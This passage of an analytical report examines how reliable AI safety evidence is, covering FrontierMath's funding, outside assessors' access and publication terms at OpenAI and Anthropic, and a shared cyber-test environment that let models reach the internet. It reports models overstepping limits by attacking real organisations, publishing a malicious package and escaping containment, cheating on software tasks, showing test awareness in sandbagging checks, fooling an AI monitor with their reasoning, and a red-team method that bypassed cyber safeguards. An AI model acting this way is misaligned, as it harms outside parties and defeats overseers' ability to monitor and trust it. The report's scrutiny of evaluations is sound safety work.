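FrontierMath also raised the question of how independent a benchmark is when a developer pays for it. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 with a FrontierMath score of just over 25 per cent, when other models were scoring below 2 per cent, according to Fortune (2025). The public learned only that day that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. A contractor for Epoch then complained in the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about this support.

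Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was preparing and would withhold. Epoch can test any model and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's funding.

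Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised for the secrecy. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and argued that developers benefit from having an uncontaminated test. Commenters wanted the agreement in writing. One of the contributing mathematicians doubted that even a written agreement would help, since nobody outside could check whether OpenAI kept to it. Others pointed out that OpenAI could keep its promise not to train on the problems and still fit its models to the test, by running the benchmark on many experimental models and keeping the changes that raised the score.

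Later results are mildly reassuring. OpenAI can see 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of those and 10 of the 20 that OpenAI can't see. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes this as "no evidence of over-fitting". GPT-5.4 Pro also did better on the hidden Tier 4 problems. On Tiers 1 to 3, it scored 52 per cent on problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42 per cent on the rest, but neither difference was statistically significant. These comparisons work only if the two groups of problems are equally hard and equally free of errors. The hidden Tier 4 problems may be easier, which could hide some benefit from access, and all the results come from the version with errors in 42 per cent of its problems.

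Secrecy is probably another reason those errors lasted. Outsiders could audit SWE-bench Pro because its tasks were public, but its answers were public too. FrontierMath's answers were much better protected, and for a year and a half hardly anyone outside Epoch and OpenAI could have noticed that many were wrong. Benchmark owners could reduce this problem by letting a few outside specialists check the answers under a confidentiality agreement.

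### Correcting past claims

When a benchmark's owner corrects it, a developer has to find every claim that cites the old scores, which is easy only if each claim names the benchmark version. The developer then has to work out new scores. The changelog on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page shows two ways to do this. In January 2026, Epoch found faults in two problems. The marking program for the first was wrong, so Epoch re-marked the saved answers. The second question was itself wrong, so the saved answers were unusable and the models had to be rerun. Epoch adjusted the scores and gave the benchmark a new version number.

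Epoch re-ran the second problem only on models that had scored above 10 per cent. That is reasonable for a public ranking, but a developer would need to include the low scorers, since those are the models it has claimed are incapable. After the June correction, Epoch likewise re-scored only a selection of notable earlier models, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

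If the developer can't repeat a test, it can calculate the worst case by counting every faulty task as a pass. The model that passed 56 tasks could have scored as much as 86, so the claim that it scores under 70 is in doubt. For a model that passed 30, the worst case is 60, so the same claim holds without new testing. The threshold may also need correcting if the developer based it on how human experts or an earlier model scored on the faulty version, because those scores were probably too low too.

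If a claim is in doubt, the developer should apply the protections that the higher score would have required while it examines the rest of the evidence. It should also check newer models whose safety cases assume that the older model was incapable.

In its two audits, OpenAI advises developers on which benchmarks to use from now on but does not mention revisiting earlier safety ratings. This matters little for o1, because OpenAI has since replaced both the model and the rating system. It would matter for any model still in use that has fewer safeguards because of a low score on a faulty test.

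## Outside assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic: access, payment and publication

An outside assessor's report is harder to check than a public benchmark, which anyone can download and inspect for errors. The assessor has often worked on an unreleased model, under a confidentiality agreement, with whatever access the developer allowed. To use the report as evidence, a reader needs to know what the assessor set out to test and what access it had.

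### OpenAI's three forms of outside testing

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes independent evaluations, methodology reviews and probing by subject-matter experts.

In an independent evaluation, outsiders test the model with their own methods. Outside teams tested how well GPT-5 could work alone for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems, among other things. Such tests can support an inability claim directly, or a safeguard claim if the filters were on. They also reduce the risk of a common-cause failure, provided the outsiders haven't built their tests from the same materials as the developer.

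In a methodology review, outsiders examine the developer's tests but don't run any themselves. The review supports the claim that those tests would probably have revealed a dangerous capability, but it doesn't confirm the scores. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, points out in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that such a review cannot catch mistakes that appear only when someone runs the tests.

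In expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their field and fill in a survey. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave a panel of experts a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, and let them invent biological scenarios. The experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. This method can reveal practical help that a fixed set of questions would miss. But the novice scores are experts' opinions about beginners, so they have the same weakness as the biologists' labels in the novice example.

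The Forum's report adds two other kinds of review. In a replication, an outsider repeats the developer's test to check the result. In a holistic review, the outsider examines the whole argument from evidence to conclusion, which is close to reviewing a safety case. The Forum warns that documents describe how safeguards are meant to work and may not show reviewers how they work in practice. For example, someone reviewing only Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 would have had to think to ask about the vendor platforms that lacked biological filters.

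### The review of the gpt-oss tests

In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and train further. Users can train away its refusals, so OpenAI tested how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Its researchers trained versions to be as good as possible at biology or cyberattacks, then checked whether any reached the "High" level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. They concluded that none did.

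OpenAI asked outsiders to review this work, not repeat it. It explained that the experiments needed infrastructure and skills that few organisations outside the major AI companies have. That is a fair reason, but it means only the developer has run the most important test.

The reviewers received a draft paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from the same procedure on an older model, o4-mini. One reviewer was METR, a non-profit that studies whether people could lose control of AI systems. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk, would improve the tests or the effort to draw out dangerous capabilities, and would take no more than 14 business days. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations within those limits and marked six as highly urgent. It did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea.

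Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a biology benchmark that tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the experts' scores on all of four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a claim that a new model was below High might depend largely on this benchmark. METR asked OpenAI to check that its ProtocolQA results were robust and to train the model on more material like the benchmark's, in case a malicious user did the same. OpenAI re-ran all the models on a corrected version of the benchmark, because the earlier version had overestimated performance, and added procedures with deliberate errors to the training data.

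METR also recommended that OpenAI separate refusals from real inability, show how scores rose with more attempts, and say what resources it assumed an attacker would have. METR judged that OpenAI had implemented these too, although OpenAI showed the effect of extra attempts for only one test.

METR's remaining urgent request was for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it makes a "holistic" judgement. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. A safety case that the model is below High needs both a reliable measurement and a check of the result against the threshold. METR could help make the measurement more reliable, but nobody outside OpenAI could do the check without knowing the threshold.

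OpenAI's gpt-oss model card lists the criteria as clarified, but METR called that recommendation only partially addressed. This probably explains why OpenAI counts nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's figures add up to eight.

The card also explains why OpenAI rejected three of the reviewers' recommendations. OpenAI declined to rerun every test and take the best of several attempts because it expected little gain. It kept ProtocolQA, despite a recommendation to drop it as too imperfect, because removing it would have left a gap. It also declined to estimate how much gpt-oss could help by answering questions that closed models refuse. Closed models rarely refused the harmless questions in its tests, so OpenAI thought the estimate would reveal little about real malicious use. The decision not to retest matters most for an inability claim, since taking the best of several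 attempts can only raise a score.

OpenAI also got some independent testing. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found that a version of gpt-oss-120b trained for misuse generally did better on biological tasks than the ordinary version of DeepSeek's R1, an open model, but was less reliable than o3. These results support a comparison between the models but don't establish that any of them is safe.

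### What "found nothing" depends on

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and listed what OpenAI had provided: the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version apparently without the usual safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. Without such a list, a reader who learns that an assessor found nothing dangerous cannot tell whether the model lacked dangerous capabilities, withheld them or was poorly equipped to show them.

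An assessor's equipment affects the results because current models do much of their work through a harness, the software that gives them tools and memory. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better at simulated cyberattacks when the harness condensed the record of the model's earlier steps to keep the important parts available. A tester with a simpler harness would have underestimated the model's ability.

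The number of tokens a model can use in a test also affects its score. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. OpenAI says that a score obtained while performance is still rising is only a lower bound on the model's capability.

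An assessor who makes too few attempts can miss an attack that a model is able to complete. Suppose a model completes a certain attack in 2 per cent of attempts. An assessor who tries 20 times has a 67 per cent chance of seeing no success (0.98 to the power of 20), while an attacker who tries 200 times has a 98 per cent chance of at least one. If each attempt costs $100, a success costs $5,000 on average, which is cheap for a criminal group. OpenAI therefore wants reports to consider the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate.

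Safeguard tests also depend on the testers' methods, so a report based on simple prompts supports only the claim that the safeguards resist simple prompts. Red-teamers from the UK institute found a single method that got past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards on all the malicious requests OpenAI had provided, and they used Codex to build a harness that applied it automatically. If they had only typed individual prompts, they might have missed how easily an attacker could repeat the method.

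Access to a model's reasoning can change how a reader interprets a good result. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead its developers to block its release or make it unlearn something. The model answered almost everything correctly. But Apollo could also read its reasoning, which in 52 per cent of those tests showed moderate or stronger signs that the model knew someone was testing its alignment, compared with none in the control condition.

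Evaluations can also overestimate a model's capabilities. METR initially estimated that GPT-5.4 had about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person 13 hours. After people reviewed the successes and METR excluded those the model had achieved by cheating, the estimate fell to about six hours.

Some premises can come only from the developer. METR concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, with "no risk-critical changes" in areas including its architecture and training incentives. An assessor can't observe how OpenAI trained the model just by giving it tasks. METR's conclusion may be right, but a safety case that cites it should list the developer's information as a separate premise.

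### Approval before publication

An assessor's contract determines which findings reach the public. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require assessors to submit their work for written approval before publication. Results from an unreleased model and the terms of the contract both count as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy.

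METR's reports on the models above state that OpenAI had to approve them. METR says it did not change its conclusions about gpt-oss after the review. But it did cut a reference, in its discussion of the criteria for High, to differences between the published version of OpenAI's paper and the draft, which OpenAI considered confidential. The deletion was small, but it concerned the only urgent request that OpenAI had not fully met.

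A right of approval weakens favourable reports as evidence, even if the developer never edits them. Suppose an assessor always clears a safe model and misses the problem in a dangerous one 20 per cent of the time. A clean report is then five times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one. If the developer instead hires three such assessors, whose mistakes are independent, it can publish one clean report and block the others. At least one assessor will clear a dangerous model 49 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8³), so the published report is only about twice as likely for a safe model. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has done this. It could let readers rule this out by publishing a list of all the assessments it commissioned.

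Developers have good reasons for confidentiality. A detailed account of a filter can help an attacker get past it, and customers haven't agreed to let outsiders read their conversations. Assessors can also be hacked. METR's *Updates* describe how attackers stole one of its API keys in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive. The Forum's report recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need. That makes sense for security but is hard to apply to an investigation, because an assessor looking for unknown problems can't say in advance which records it will need.

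These reasons justify withholding technical details, and sometimes the evidence behind a finding, but they are much weaker reasons for letting a developer stop an assessor from publishing the conclusion.

### The embedded assessors at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that day that his company would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included outside assessment.

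Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* says an evaluator should not own shares in the developer or take its funding. Accenture would fail the letter's test because of the joint business group, and the article's funding test because Anthropic will pay it.

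The arrangement with METR, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, is stronger. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval, though Anthropic can make limited redactions in areas like these. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

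These terms followed a dispute over what assessors could publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Architecture is one example, since METR's conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max depended partly on the model having no risky architectural changes. At Anthropic, METR will have to accept some premises like this without verifying them.

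Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside assessors, and METR has the highest. Assessors at the middle level get less information but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report, where Anthropic disclosed the missing filters. An outside opinion is most useful on that chapter, but Anthropic could refuse to let SecureBio publish one. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

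In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, an article for the legal website Just Security, Aswad (2026) asked whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. The METR terms on publication are encouraging. But Anthropic still chooses its assessors, and an assessor that displeases it has no right to return.

### The embedded assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November give its four assessors narrower tasks.

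| Assessor | What it examines | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce, a research lab | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
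| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Training runs, to help find and fix bad behaviour | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The four do different kinds of work. Transluce is doing a methodology review. Goodfire's work is close to what the Forum calls supplementation, in which outsiders add to the developer's own expertise. It could make the models safer without giving outside readers much evidence. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and will see sample checkpoints and monitoring records.

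According to terms that thezvi quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

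Critics say the assessors' access falls well short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list gets in touch, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. thezvi points out that none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

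OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. In a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says assessors receive source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. That is considerably more than access to a finished model, which is what most earlier assessors had. But the critics are right about the promise, because an employee can usually message a colleague without asking permission.

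Some of the November plans were still only intentions. OpenAI and METR had agreed only provisionally on another test of OpenAI's monitoring systems, and Transluce's longer second assessment was planned for early 2027. Anthropic was still in talks with Hugging Face in October.

### The dismissal of three researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026, while it was negotiating with assessors. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

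The three researchers say OpenAI fired them on a pretext. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). He said he had never shared its intellectual property. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). In a joint letter, the three warned that the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking openly.

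OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it says an investigation found a serious breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter". According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company had earlier told the Wall Street Journal that the misconduct went further than sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI agreed with the letter's call to keep models monitorable and said it was finalising contracts with assessors.

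OpenAI has not said publicly what the further breach was, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its relationship with METR, but METR was among the November assessors. Whichever account is right, the dispute could affect the evidence, because assessors depend on employees to tell them what is missing from the documents, and employees who are unsure what they may share will probably share less. If an assessor writes that no employee raised a concern, it should also report how many it interviewed and whether a manager was present.

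### Who pays the assessors

OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or in credit for using its models, though some decline payment. It says payment never depends on the result. That removes the most direct incentive to report favourable results, but an assessor that hopes for another contract may still avoid offending OpenAI.

METR avoids this by not accepting payment. Its *Featured Research* page says so above a list of its work with companies, which includes its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face attack. That month, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it can afford to refuse payment. However, it has accepted free model access and tokens from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI counts such credit as compensation. A non-profit would struggle to test expensive models without such support, and losing a company's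 access would hurt METR's research more than losing a fee.

An unpaid assessor can still run short of time. Mother Jones reports that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Because the investigators disclosed this, readers can discount the parts that depend on the agents.

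### Whether companies act on what assessors find

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies respond to outside findings. Its researchers collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks, and 179 of those met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86 per cent, they found no specific and proportionate public response. They documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings and binding action in only one case.

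The study counted a response only if the company publicly attributed a particular fix, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, to the finding. A company that quietly fixed a problem would therefore appear among the 154. Some companies may have good reason not to describe a fix, especially if doing so would show attackers what to try next. The study shows that companies seldom document their responses, but it doesn't establish how often they respond.

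OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that a US government team found two new security holes in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and says such work has led to stronger protections. A developer is naturally more likely to publicise the problems it has fixed.

If an assessor reports a way around a filter and the developer never responds, the finding remains a defeater of the safety case's safeguard claim. The developer may have fixed the filter, but a reviewer has no reason to assume so until the developer shows them the fix or the assessor tries the attack again.

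## The faulty test environment shared by four developers

The company Irregular tests whether unreleased AI models could carry out cyberattacks. It builds simulated company networks, gives a model a target inside one, and tells the developer how far the model got. Developers therefore rely on Irregular's computers as well as its findings. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during Irregular's tests, because test networks that the developers thought were sealed were connected to the internet.

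The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and find a secret piece of text on it. Developers run them without the filters that block cyberattacks in released models, to measure what the model itself can do. A poor result can support an inability claim.

### How each developer found out

As far as public accounts show, neither Irregular nor any of its four customers noticed the intrusions when they happened. The earliest known intrusion was in January. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from an unrelated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the review on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations that day, and had identified three incidents by the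 next. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to contact the three affected organisations. It reached two, neither of which had detected anything.

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular then notified its other affected customers. The public heard from each company separately.

| Developer | What its models did | How it learned | When it told the public |
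|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four incidents in seven test runs | Its own searches, in July and August | 30 July (three incidents) and 9 September (the fourth) |
| OpenAI | Compromised a website that shared the fictional target's name | Irregular, in late July | 4 August |
| Meta | Exploited a weakness in an outside service | Irregular, in late July | By 7 August |
| Google | Broke into three companies' systems in May | Irregular, in late July | 18 September |

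Meta promised a full retrospective once it had the facts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that when a journalist asked Irregular on 7 August whether the fault had affected any other clients, its spokesperson would not "go into further details". Irregular had already told Google by then, but for another six weeks anyone outside the two companies who relied on Irregular's tests of Google's Gemini models could not have known that the fault affected those tests. Irregular could have published the dates of the fault and described the affected tests without naming its clients, even if it owed them confidentiality.

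### One scenario or several

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to "a single evaluation scenario", in which the model helps a malicious employee access a medium-sized company's production database. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company and checked that no real company or website used it, but they missed a little-known domain that did. The instructions gave the model the target's addresses inside the simulation, and in nearly all runs the model stayed inside it. In a handful, the model targeted the real domain instead.

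This matches only the first of the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, in which four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target. Anthropic says each incident involved a different fictional scenario. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems ran it. In the third, an internal research model that couldn't reach its assigned target scanned about 9,000 others on the internet and broke into one. The open connection, rather than the coincidence of company names, explains the second and third incidents.

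Irregular acknowledges that internet access controls caused most of the problems, and that its post deals mainly with the incident involving the shared name. A customer still needs to know which description is right, because it can set aside the results if only one scenario was at fault, but if the fault was in the network setup that several scenarios shared, it needs to check every result from that setup. Irregular says it disabled "the affected evaluation", in the singular, and reviewed all relevant logs.

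The companies also describe the cause a little differently. Irregular says it provided internet access unintentionally, but adds that controlled access is sometimes essential for realism because real attackers use the internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. They probably never agreed in writing whether these networks should be sealed. Irregular now plans a clearer process for documenting each test's setup and assumptions.

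Someone could have found the open connection in minutes by trying to load an outside web page from inside the environment. Finding the attacks by reading transcripts was much harder. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run and surrounded by attacks the model was supposed to make. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts from its evaluations. Its July search found six bad runs among 141,006, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including any of them. To have a 95 per cent chance, Anthropic would have had to review 39 per cent of the runs.

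### The search that missed a batch

Anthropic's review was the kind of impact assessment that Mercor's customers needed after the breach at Mercor. Anthropic has published enough about the review to show where it went wrong.

The 141,006 runs were those in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet during a cyber evaluation. To save time, Anthropic had AI agents do the search, but they missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, which it had asked to investigate. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

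SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that in that run the model accidentally disabled its own target, which made the exercise impossible. It tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test setup prevented it from doing so. It then reached the internet, gained administrator access to an outside organisation's system, and read one person's private information. The run ended only when the model used up its computing budget.

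Even an accurate search can't find problems in transcripts it doesn't cover. Anthropic's first search was particularly prone to missing relevant transcripts because Anthropic decided where to look based on its beliefs about which environments had internet access, and the fault was an error in those beliefs.

The second search started from a much wider set of about 481 million transcripts. It included all transcripts from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments, and logs from subagents (copies of a model that do part of a larger task). A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2 per cent, that contained signs of internet access such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

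This is a better design, because the first pass relied on the transcripts' contents rather than on anyone's beliefs about the environments. The result is still less conclusive than the size of the search suggests. A scan that detects only half of such incidents would find all four known ones about 6 per cent of the time. The actual scan also probably did better on these four than it would on unfamiliar incidents, because its designers already knew about them. Planting invented incidents of different kinds among the transcripts would test how well it detects unfamiliar ones.

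Using Claude as the reviewer raises another doubt. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, also a language model, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. When researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. The wider search did find the Mythos 5 incident, but a reviewer with the same weakness could overlook a similar one. Network logs would be a useful cross-check, because they record the addresses a model contacted regardless of its written reasoning.

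A developer in Anthropic's position could start by listing every run in the period and recording why it excluded any group. It could also compare its own count of runs with the supplier's, which would reveal a missing batch. These checks take longer, and Anthropic was right not to delay warning the affected organisations until they were complete. It could have published the results of its quick search as provisional and stated which dates, models and types of test the search covered.

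Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked for those details in a letter to Anthropic on 2 September. He complained that the company's 24 August reply to his earlier questions had not fully explained what the 141,006 runs covered or whether the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident a week after his letter. It has said only that it found the missing batch in August, so it is unclear whether it knew about the batch when it sent the reply.

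### What Anthropic said the models believed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they were attacking were part of a simulation. Anthropic had told them in the prompt that they had no internet access. It was also somewhat reassured that its most recent model, the internal research model, had stopped when it realised its target was real.

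By September, Anthropic had largely withdrawn this account. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, and that the models pursued their task recklessly.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers took the outputs Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed them to fresh copies of the model, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified such signs in only about 1 per cent of its actions. The model could evidently recognise these signs but mostly explained them away or ignored them.

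Anthropic also re-ran the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, after adding stronger signs that the internet was real. These signs raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it took actions outside the test environment about 45 per cent of the time with or without them. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet always stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22 per cent of runs.

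The internal research model stopped its attack, but this encouraging behaviour also looks less reliable than it did in July. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the transcript, the model continued the attack in most cases, so it may have stopped by chance in the original run.

Anthropic is cautious about these methods because the models' answers changed with the wording of the questions and other language models did much of the grading. The researchers found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew it was being misleading. Still, the July statement was an untested claim about a model's motives, based on the model's own account, and any safety case that cited it would now need correcting.

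Constantin argues that the misconfigured environment was a problem of supplier management, not a case of four companies losing control of their models. There was only one fault, but it only gave the models an opportunity to misbehave, and fixing it doesn't show how they would behave if another test environment had a gap. To find out, Anthropic built a simulated exercise with a similar fault. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake, so nobody knows how far the results apply to real systems. Anthropic's usual pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this serious, which weakens any claim about a model's behaviour that depends on those tests.

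### What happened to the scores

The intrusions happened during tests meant to produce evidence. None of the four developers appears to have said publicly whether it kept, corrected or withdrew the scores from affected runs, or whether it changed a system card, the developer's description of a model and its test results. Irregular has not disclosed this either.

The open internet connection could have raised or lowered scores. A model that can search the web may find tools or information that the test's designers meant it to do without, which makes it look more capable. A model may also waste its run on the internet. Mythos 5, for example, spent most of its session trying to publish a package and ran out of time while preparing another. If the scorer records such a run as a failure, the model looks less capable than it is, which is the more dangerous error for an inability claim.

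Seven runs would barely change an average over thousands, but other runs may also be useless as evidence. Anthropic's searches looked for serious harm to outsiders, so a run in which the model harmed no one but looked something up online before solving the exercise would not count as an incident of similar severity. To correct the evidence, a developer would need to identify every run in which the model used the connection.

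Suppose a model succeeds in 12 of 100 runs of one scenario, and the developer states in its safety case that the success rate is below 20 per cent. Network logs show that the model reached the internet in 10 of the 88 failed runs. Excluding those 10 runs raises the rate only to 13 per cent. But if the model would have succeeded in all 10 in a sealed environment, the true rate is 22 per cent, so the claim is in doubt until someone repeats them in one. These numbers are invented, but developers hold the records needed to do the same calculation for the real tests.

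The problem also affects comparisons between models. Irregular usually tests the model intended for release against an older one as a baseline. Both may have had the same connection, but the newer model might be better at using it, or more inclined to go outside the exercise.

### Two tests in one environment

A developer might reasonably run two different cyber tests so that one can catch a danger the other misses. Suppose each test misses a dangerous ability 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2).

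Now suppose that both tests run in the same environment, which is faulty 10 per cent of the time, and that a fault hides the danger from both. For example, the model might get lost on the internet in both tests and fail them. In the other 90 per cent of cases the tests work as before. The chance that both miss the danger is then

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2^2 = 0.136,$$

or 13.6 per cent, more than three times the figure for independent tests. This is a common-cause failure, and adding more tests in the same environment does little to help. With a third, the chance that all of them miss the danger falls only to 10.7 per cent, and it can never fall below 10, because the fault defeats every test at once. Moving the second test to a separate environment helps more, even if that one is just as likely to be faulty. Each test would then miss the danger 28 per cent of the time on its own, but both would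 miss it only 7.8 per cent of the time.

The calculation uses 20 per cent as the miss rate in a working environment. If that figure already includes the environment's faults, both tests miss the danger about 11 per cent of the time, which is still far more than 4 per cent.

The same reasoning applies across companies. If Irregular's tests had found that none of four developers' models could carry out a certain attack, a government official might have taken this as four separate findings, even though a fault in the shared environment could have made all of them wrong. To notice such links, a reader needs to know who wrote the report, who built each test and whose computers it ran on.

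Some incidents that summer had other causes. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test in which the model took unauthorised actions against real people and projects. OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment meant to contain them. Using a different assessor or environment removes the shared fault but may introduce a new one.

### Anthropic's requirements for partners

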